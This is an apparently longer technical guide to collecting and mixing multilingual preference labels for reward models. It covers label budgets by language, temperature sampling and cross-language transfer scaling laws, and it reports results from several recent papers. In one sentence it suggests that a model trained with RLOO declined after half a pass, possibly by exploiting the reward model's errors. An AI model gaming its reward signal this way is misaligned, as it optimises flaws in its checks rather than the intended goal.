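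No published experiment appears to have compared these methods across languages. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) used up to 500 labelled pairs to train a small classifier on a language model's internal representations, then used the classifier to label 50,000 more pairs. In seven widely used languages, such classifiers identified the preferred answer 65% to 69% of the time. But for preferences from people in different countries and age groups, the difference between preferred and rejected answers was clear in the pretrained model and weak or absent after alignment training. An aligned model may therefore be a poor guide to which pairs a community should label.

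### Selecting data by community

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) selects data by community, but only from pairs that people have already labelled. The method, SCPO, starts with a general reward model and preference labels from one country, such as Chile or Mexico. It mainly keeps pairs where the country's label contradicts the general model, and gives less weight to the most extreme contradictions. This can reduce training data by half or more, but the developer has already paid for every label.

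The benefit of selection depended on the reward model. Starting from an older OpenAssistant model, SCPO reached an average accuracy of 63.4% across seven countries, compared with 62.1% for training on all of each country's data. In a separate comparison, its selection beat a random subset of the same size by 3.5 points. With the newer Tülu 3 model, selection lowered accuracy from 62.9% to 61.8%. All the data was in English, so the study provides no evidence about differences between languages.

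Keeping only the contradictions, without reducing the weight of extreme ones, lowered average accuracy to 46.9% with the OpenAssistant model and 39.1% with Tülu 3, both worse than guessing. The models had apparently learned to reverse the general model's judgments, including the many that people in the country shared. A developer who buys labels for difficult pairs should keep ordinary pairs in the training data too.

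Labels that contradict the reward model could still help decide which labels to buy next. If a random sample of Indonesian labels contradicts an English-trained reward model mostly on advice about family life, the next Indonesian labels should cover more prompts on that topic. Some contradictions will be annotators' mistakes, so it's worth having a second Indonesian speaker check them before buying more labels.

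### A procedure in rounds

The following procedure combines these findings, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It assumes five languages and a budget of 10,000 judgments that remains after setting aside money for test data.

1. **Run a pilot.** Label 400 varied pairs in each language. Hold back a random 200 from training and have a second speaker judge them too. This uses 3,000 judgments.
2. **Train one shared reward model** on the other pilot pairs and any existing data, including English.
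3. **Measure the shortfall.** To allow for errors in the labels, subtract how often the reward model matches the original label on the held-back pairs from how often the second speaker does. Call the result s_l, and set it to zero if it is negative.
4. **Buy 3,500 labels.** Give each language a quota of 350. Divide the other 1,750 judgments' worth of money so that the number of labels is proportional to w_l s_l / c_l, where w_l is the language's weight and c_l is the cost of a label.
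5. **Choose the pairs.** In each language, choose half at random and half with a selection rule, such as varied answers or large plausible differences.
6. **Retrain, measure again and spend the remaining 3,500 judgments** in the same way. If a large purchase brought no measurable improvement in a language, give it only its quota.

With equal weights and prices, languages with shortfalls of 12, 8, 4, 1 and 0 points would get 1,190, 910, 630, 420 and 350 labels in the first round. The rule in step 6 limits spending where the problem is the base model rather than a lack of labels.

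The quotas are large because the shortfall estimates are imprecise. If the second speaker and the reward model disagree on 30% of the held-back pairs, the standard error of the shortfall is about 4 points. More frequent rounds would mean reacting to noise, because a few hundred new labels rarely change accuracy enough to measure.

Choosing half the pairs at random also tests the selection rule. The developer can train one reward model on the random half and another on the selected half, then compare them on the same test pairs. If the model trained on the selected half is no better, the developer can buy random pairs in the next round.

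## Setting each language's share of the training mixture

However a developer divides the budget, the collection will probably be uneven, with hundreds of thousands of preference pairs in English and perhaps only a few hundred in Indonesian. The developer can still give Indonesian a larger share of training by adjusting the mixing ratio.

Changing the shares changes what the model learns to do well. If each training example comes from language l with probability p_l, training minimizes

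p_1 × (average loss in language 1) + … + p_L × (average loss in language L)

A language's share, p_l, can be smaller than its weight, w_l, if training on the other languages greatly improves the model's performance in that language. If a language has very few labels, giving it a large share requires repeating them.

### Temperature sampling

A common rule sets each share from the number of pairs the developer owns, n_l, and a constant T called the temperature (unrelated to the one that corrects a model's confidence):

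p_l = n_l^(1/T) / (n_1^(1/T) + … + n_L^(1/T))

With T = 1, each language's share is proportional to its number of pairs. With T = 2, a language with 100 times as many pairs as another gets 10 times the share. As T grows, the shares become closer to equal.

The HelpSteer3 dataset from Wang and colleagues is a realistic test case. It has about 32,400 English pairs, 2,435 Chinese and 169 Indonesian, with 11 other languages in between. The table applies the formula to all 14 languages, assuming that training uses 40,476 examples, the dataset's total number of pairs.

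| Temperature | English share (%) | Chinese share (%) | Indonesian share (%) | Times each Indonesian pair appears | Effective number of pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80.1 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 1 | 40,500 |
| 2 | 37.6 | 10.3 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 16,400 |
| 5 | 15.1 | 9.0 | 5.3 | 12.6 | 7,700 |
| Equal shares | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 17.1 | 5,400 |

The last column gives the effective number of pairs, calculated with a formula from survey statistics, 1 / (p_1²/n_1 + … + p_L²/n_L). This is how many equally weighted pairs would teach a preference shared by all 14 languages, such as one for correct arithmetic, with the same precision. It falls as T rises because training relies increasingly on a few heavily repeated pairs. Equal shares give Indonesian 17 times the weight, but reduce the effective number of pairs for shared preferences by 87%.

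### How often to repeat a label

Showing 169 pairs 17 times repeats their labeling errors without adding information. If 15% of the labels are wrong, the reward model trains on about 25 wrong labels 17 times each. The loss never quite reaches zero, so the model can keep reducing it on those pairs by memorizing them and pushing each pair's two scores further apart.

Larger models may reach this point sooner. In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models on 200 million tokens of Arabic (a token is a word or part of one), repeated up to 100 times. Loss on new Arabic text was lowest after 69 repetitions for the model with 150 million parameters, 27 for 380 million, 21 for 600 million and 7 for 1.43 billion.

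Pretraining text differs greatly from preference labels, so we can't infer from these numbers how often a reward model can be trained on the same pair. Reward models usually have billions of parameters and are normally trained for one pass through the data, so a cautious developer could cap repetition at about four passes and monitor accuracy on held-out pairs in the repeated language. For the HelpSteer3 data with T = 2, that cap would lower the Indonesian share from 2.7% to 1.7%.

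The mixing ratio also affects any learning curve the developer measures. If 169 Indonesian pairs seem to have no effect when they make up 0.4% of training, the reason may be their small share rather than the labels themselves. It is worth trying a higher share before concluding that Indonesian labels aren't worth buying.

### The same number of prompts in more languages

In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) divided a fixed total of 50,000 training prompts among progressively more languages. They started from Aya 23 8B, a chat model for 23 languages, and used an existing reward model to supply the labels. One mixture was entirely English, another had 10,000 prompts each in English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese, and a third had about 2,200 in each of the 23 languages. They also tried a larger mixture with 10,000 prompts in every language.

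The team trained the chat model on each mixture separately with DPO and RLOO. DPO used fixed preference pairs. RLOO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates new answers during training and the reward model scores them. GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model with the original on 200 prompts per language. The table shows the win percentage minus the loss percentage.

| Training prompts | DPO, average of 23 languages | DPO, English | RLOO, average of 23 languages | RLOO, English |
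| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 in English | 2.7 | 18.5 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| 50,000 in 5 languages | 4.7 | 22.0 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| 50,000 in 23 languages | 9.9 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 230,000 in 23 languages | 11.2 | 26.5 | 16.4 | 18.0 |

With DPO, spreading the same number of pairs over 23 languages raised the average margin from 2.7 to 9.9 points. Making the dataset 4.6 times as large then raised it only to 11.2, a difference that could be due to chance. The English results are less certain, with a standard error of about 6 points each, so the fall from 18.5 to 8.0 may be partly noise, although some loss would be unsurprising with 96% fewer English pairs.

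Languages that weren't in the training data benefited too. With RLOO, the 22 languages missing from the English mixture had an average margin of 7.3 points, and the 18 missing from the five-language mixture averaged 19.4. The published averages imply a margin of only about 15.7 for the five languages that were included. With DPO, the missing languages had much smaller margins, at 2.0 for the English mixture and 3.8 for the five-language mixture.

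The RLOO results are of little help in deciding how to mix labels, because the mixture changed only the language of the prompts, and the reward model that scored the new answers already worked well in other languages. With 230,000 prompts, the trained model performed best after half a pass and then deteriorated, possibly because it had learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

The DPO results are more relevant, but each non-English pair compared an answer that a multilingual model wrote in the target language with a machine translation of an English answer. The reward model rejected the translated answers 91% of the time, so these pairs mainly trained the chat model to avoid text that sounds translated. The English pairs couldn't have this effect because they contained no translated answers. Some of the apparent benefit of using more languages may therefore come from this difference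 in the pairs.

The best number of languages also depended on the task. On open-ended prompts, RLOO did about equally well with 5 and 23 languages. On summarization, the win rate was 70.7% with 23 languages and 65.1% with 5.

Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, found a similar benefit for unseen languages when training a 3.35-billion-parameter model to reason in the user's language. They combined a large English dataset with up to 5,000 translated examples in each of one, two or ten other languages. Covering more languages didn't lower accuracy, and it made the model more likely to reason in languages without translated examples. However, the ten-language mixture also had up to ten times as many non-English examples as the one-language mixtures, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more languages from that of more data. Dang and colleagues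 separated the two by holding the total fixed.

### When combining datasets lowers accuracy

In HelpSteer3, adding data from more languages seemed to make a reward model worse. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on different parts of the dataset and tested them on two English benchmarks. RM-Bench includes hard pairs, in which the worse answer is longer or more elaborately formatted. JudgeBench tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

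| Training data | RM-Bench (%) | RM-Bench, hard pairs (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,063 multilingual pairs | 82.4 | 80.0 | 69.4 |
| 32,413 English pairs | 79.9 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| All 40,476 pairs | 78.5 | 71.9 | 68.9 |

The model trained without any English pairs did best on RM-Bench, even though the test is in English and the model had a quarter as much training data as the English one. On JudgeBench, the English model did better than the one trained without English. The model trained on everything had the lowest overall score on both benchmarks.

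Much of the difference comes from how the models treat long answers. When Wang and colleagues replaced a short wrong answer with a longer one, the English model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell from 84.7% to 78.3%.

We can't attribute this to language alone. Different companies managed the multilingual and English annotators, and the multilingual annotators gave milder judgments. The multilingual prompts came from conversations that ended in April 2023, while most English prompts came from a newer collection. The multilingual prompts may also have been easier. Any of these differences could have affected how strongly the labels favored length.

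A developer who raises a language's share also gives more weight to the habits of its annotators. With 169 Indonesian pairs, a handful of people could have a large influence. Before combining datasets, it makes sense to compare how often annotators in each language preferred the longer answer.

The English pairs are worth keeping despite the RM-Bench result. Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts. The English reward model raised its score from 62.4 to 87.0, while the multilingual one raised it only to 69.8.

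Combining the data was also less harmful for reward models that write a critique before giving a score. When trained on all the data, this kind of model reached 82.7% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, where it beat the versions trained on only part of the data. But these experiments included or excluded whole parts of the dataset rather than varying their shares, and neither benchmark shows which mixture would be best for Korean users.

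### A dataset with 72 languages

The number of languages in a dataset can be a poor guide to each language's share. *mR3* uses 100,000 training examples in 72 languages, but 26 of the languages account for 95% of them. More than 20 languages, including Klingon, have only 34 examples in total.

This mixture came from filtering examples by difficulty rather than from setting each language's share. The team started with over 3 million examples and had GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model, answer them in three ways: with English instructions and English reasoning, with target-language instructions and English reasoning, and with the target language for both. The team kept only examples that the model got right every time. It then removed those that a smaller model solved in all five attempts and prioritized the hardest of the rest.

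This procedure kept only 41% of the HelpSteer3 examples, and it could remove many of those a multilingual developer most needs. A language in which the large model reasons badly will lose more of its data. The filter also discards pairs on which native annotators disagree with the model, even when the annotators are right.

The team also varied the amount of data while training Qwen3-4B. The averages below cover seven benchmarks, not all of them about preferences.

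| Training examples | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 79.6 |
| 10,000 | 80.5 |
| 25,000 | 80.4 |
| 50,000 | 80.6 |
| 100,000 | 82.1 |

Results barely improved between 10,000 and 50,000 examples, then jumped at 100,000, which doesn't fit a curve with steadily diminishing returns. A learning curve can therefore rise again after a flat stretch, and a developer who had stopped at 50,000 might have wrongly concluded that more data was useless.

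*mR3* attributes its gains over earlier reward models to multilingual data, but a comparison at similar training-set sizes gives weaker support. One earlier model was trained from Qwen3-4B on 14,000 English-only examples. Training the same base model on 10,000 of the *mR3* examples scored higher on M-RewardBench (86.1% against 84.6%), but not on the native Indonesian test (70.0% against 70.8%) or on MM-Eval, a test in 18 languages (79.3% against 79.4%). The two training sets also differ in subject matter, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language.

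The order of the examples mattered less than their number. Going from easy to hard gave an average of 82.1. A random order gave 81.7, as did starting with English and then shuffling everything together. The worst order, which put the English examples first and the other languages second, each sorted from easy to hard, averaged 80.3. Mixing the languages throughout training therefore seems a safe default. Mofakhami and colleagues likewise got better results from training on all their data together than from adding it in stages.

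### Scaling laws that include transfer

None of these preference experiments produced a formula for choosing shares. Pretraining researchers have developed several, because training a large model on every plausible mixture would be too expensive. They use small training runs to fit a scaling law, which predicts a model's loss from its size and training data, and then look for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.

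Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, used 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They predict the loss in a target language as

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D_eff^β

N is the number of parameters, E is a floor, and A, B, α and β are constants to fit. D_eff is the effective amount of data:

D_eff = S(D_t) + τ_1 S(D_1) + τ_2 S(D_2) + τ_3 S(D_3) + τ_other S(D_other)

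Here D_t is the number of training tokens in the target language. D_1 to D_3 are the tokens in the three languages that most often accompany it in the training mixtures, and D_other covers everything else. Each weight τ is the number of target-language tokens that one token from another source is worth, like t in the allocation formula with transfer.

The function S discounts repeated text. If a language has U different tokens and training shows D in total, then S(D) = D as long as D is no larger than U. Beyond that,

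S(D) = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

The constant λ controls how quickly repetition loses its value. However often training repeats the text, S never exceeds U × (1 + 1/λ).

When Longpre and colleagues tested the law on new mixtures, it explained 82% of the variation in loss. A version that counted only target-language data explained 64%, and an earlier law that grouped languages by family explained 70%.

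The same formula can suggest how often to repeat scarce preference labels. Suppose a developer cares only about Swahili, has plenty of unused English pairs, and can train on a fixed number of examples. After r showings of each Swahili pair, one more showing is worth e^(−λ(r − 1)) new Swahili pairs, while an English pair in its place is worth τ. The developer should keep repeating the Swahili pairs until the two are equal, which gives

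r = 1 + ln(1/τ) / λ

If λ is 1 and an English pair is worth a tenth of a Swahili one, it is best to show each Swahili pair about 3.3 times. If an English pair is worth half a Swahili one, the best number falls to 1.7, because better transfer makes repetition less useful. With 10,000 English pairs, 500 Swahili pairs and 10,500 training examples, showing each Swahili pair 3.3 times would give Swahili a 16% share. Temperature sampling with T = 2 would give it 18%.

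These values of λ and τ are made up, and nobody appears to have measured λ for preference labels. The formula also assumes that repetition never does harm, even after it stops helping. In the Arabic experiments, loss eventually rose as the text was repeated, so the formula could recommend too many repetitions.

### Which languages help which

*ATLAS* also includes a matrix of transfer scores for every combination of 38 source and 38 target languages. To measure a score, the team trained one model on the target language alone for 42 billion tokens. It trained another on an equal mix of the source and target languages and recorded how many tokens that model needed to reach the same loss:

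score = 2 − (tokens the bilingual model needed) / (42 billion)

If the bilingual model needed 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, the source language made no difference and the score is 0. If it needed only 63 billion, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the source language hindered learning of the target language.

Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 of the 1,444 combinations directly and estimated the rest from other training results. In the 30-language part of the matrix, English was among the five most helpful sources for 19 languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. The average score was −0.23 for language pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts.

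The benefit of sharing data between two languages was often one-sided. Across all language pairs, the score in one direction had almost no relationship to the score in the other (a correlation of −0.11). Closely related languages, such as French and Spanish, tended to help each other about equally. But a developer who learns that Russian data helps Vietnamese, a less closely related language, shouldn't assume that Vietnamese data helps Russian.

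### Two laws, two mixtures

In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured transfer with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. Calculating it exactly would require training a model on every possible set of languages, 1,023 runs for ten languages, and averaging how much adding language i lowers the loss in language j. They instead estimated the values from a single run and rescaled them so that the most helpful language for each target has a value φ_ij of 1.

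The total support that a mixture gives language j is

Θ_j = p_1 φ_1j + p_2 φ_2j + … + p_K φ_Kj

and the predicted loss is

L_j = (E_j + A_j / N^α_j + B_j / D^β_j) × Θ_j^(−γ_j)

The part in parentheses depends on the size of the model and the total amount of data, D. The constant γ_j says how strongly the mixture matters. To set the ratios, Cao and colleagues minimize the weighted sum of the losses. Raising the share of language i lowers that sum at a rate of

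w_1 γ_1 L_1 φ_i1 / Θ_1 + … + w_K γ_K L_K φ_iK / Θ_K

At the best mixture, this rate is the same for every language whose share isn't at a minimum or maximum. The rule is like the one for buying labels, but it leaves out prices because changing a language's share costs nothing. A language gets a large share if training on it helps many others, especially those with little support.

The team tested its mixture by training a model with 243 million parameters on ten languages. The total loss below is the sum of the losses on each language, weighted equally.

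| Mixture | English share (%) | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ShapleyLaw | 26.0 | 24.11 |
| Equal shares | 10.0 | 24.44 |
| Smoothed shares (equivalent to T = 2) | 13.2 | 24.68 |
| ATLAS | 1.5 | 25.35 |
| Proportions of Common Crawl, a large web archive | 61.4 | 25.49 |

ShapleyLaw gave the lowest loss, but only 1.4% lower than equal shares. It assigned French and Spanish just 1.5% each, presumably because English and German data already helped them. ATLAS did worse than equal shares, although its own developers might have fitted it better than the competing team did.

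Both laws account for transfer, but one gave English 26% and the other 1.5%. The choice of goal affected English's share even more. When Cao and colleagues used ShapleyLaw to look for the five-language mixture with the highest accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, it gave English 95.7%. The resulting model scored 35.6%, compared with 34.3% for equal shares and 35.5% for an existing mixture that was 90% English.

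The pattern of which languages help which was much more stable. The values for transfer between different languages had a correlation of 0.989 across models of 50 million and 243 million parameters.

ShapleyLaw would need a discount for repeated data, like the one in *ATLAS*, before anyone applied it to preference labels. Its formula contains no limit on the supply of data, so it counts the hundredth showing of an Indonesian pair the same as the first. Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out random mixtures with very little data in one of the languages, but a developer with 169 Indonesian pairs can't avoid it.

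### How much English added to scarce Arabic

Jeha and colleagues measured how far adding text in a plentiful language can make up for a lack of data in a scarcer one. They trained models on their 200 million Arabic tokens with and without English text, then calculated how many unique Arabic tokens an Arabic-only model would need to match the bilingual one.

| Model size (parameters) | Best share of Arabic (%) | Value of the Arabic data, judged by loss | Value of the Arabic data, judged by a benchmark |
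| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 million | 100 | no gain | no gain |
| 380 million | 33 | 2.1 times as much | 2.0 times as much |
| 600 million | 14 | 2.6 times as much | 3.1 times as much |
| 1.43 billion | 10 | 3.2 times as much | 8.1 times as much |

In the largest model, English text made 200 million Arabic tokens worth about 1.6 billion on the benchmark, but only about 640 million when judged by how well the model predicted Arabic text. Jeha and colleagues suggest that English text reduces overfitting to the repeated Arabic, which improves both measures, and supplies facts that the Arabic text lacks, which mostly improves the benchmark score.

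The benchmark probably favored English, because it consists of school science questions that the team machine-translated into Arabic, and English text contains plenty of school science. Questions about Arab customs might have shown a much smaller gain. The bilingual models also trained for longer, on up to 97 billion tokens in the largest size, compared with at most 20 billion for the Arabic-only ones, so mixing saves Arabic data but uses more computing power.

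### What to borrow for preference data

The form of these laws should be useful for reward models. A developer can treat the effective number of Tamil labels as the number of Tamil labels, discounted for repetition, plus a fraction of the labels in each other language. Estimating those fractions takes several training runs with different mixtures, but these runs can cost little compared with labels. In *mR3*, training a 4-billion-parameter model for three passes over 100,000 examples took about 8 hours on four high-end graphics processors.

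Most developers probably don't need to fit a law. They could train one reward model with shares proportional to the number of pairs, one with T = 2, and one with T = 2 plus a cap on repetition, then compare them on native test pairs in each language. It is best to compare only a few mixtures, because with 500 test pairs per language, the highest score among twenty would often be due to luck.

Pretraining rankings of which languages help a target language may partly carry over to reward models. Based on these rankings, English and languages that share the target's script are reasonable to try first, and the rankings seem to change little as models grow. But transfer in pretraining depends heavily on shared vocabulary, while reward models trained only on English can work across very different scripts. A pretraining transfer matrix is therefore better for making a shortlist of languages than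 for setting the weights τ.

The ratios shouldn't carry over to preference data. The best share of Arabic fell from 33% to 10% as the model grew, and two laws fitted to the same ten languages differed by a factor of 17 for English. The exponents describe how loss falls as a model is trained to predict text, often from scratch. A reward model starts from a base model already trained on the languages, and its pairwise accuracy may not follow the same curve.

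Pretraining laws also assume that data from a helpful language always moves the model toward the right answer in the target language. With preferences, speakers of two languages may want different things. Suppose 80% of English speakers prefer a blunt answer to a certain kind of question, while 80% of Tamil speakers prefer a tactful one. If the reward model treats the languages alike and Tamil has a share p of these training pairs, it will learn that the blunt answer wins with probability

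0.8 × (1 − p) + 0.2 × p = 0.8 − 0.6p

With a Tamil share of 10%, 74% of the preference pairs favor the blunt answer, so the model will prefer it in Tamil too. Adding English pairs can't correct this, and makes it worse if it reduces Tamil's share. The model would prefer the tactful answer only if Tamil's share exceeded 50%, and that preference would then be wrong for English speakers.

A reward model that can tell the languages apart could learn both preferences, but it would need Tamil labels. To check for this conflict, a developer can raise the English share and see whether accuracy falls on native Tamil pairs about manners, advice or other matters of taste. If accuracy falls on those pairs but not on mathematics, the two kinds of prompt need different mixtures, with English pairs supplying most of the mathematics and Tamil pairs most of the rest.
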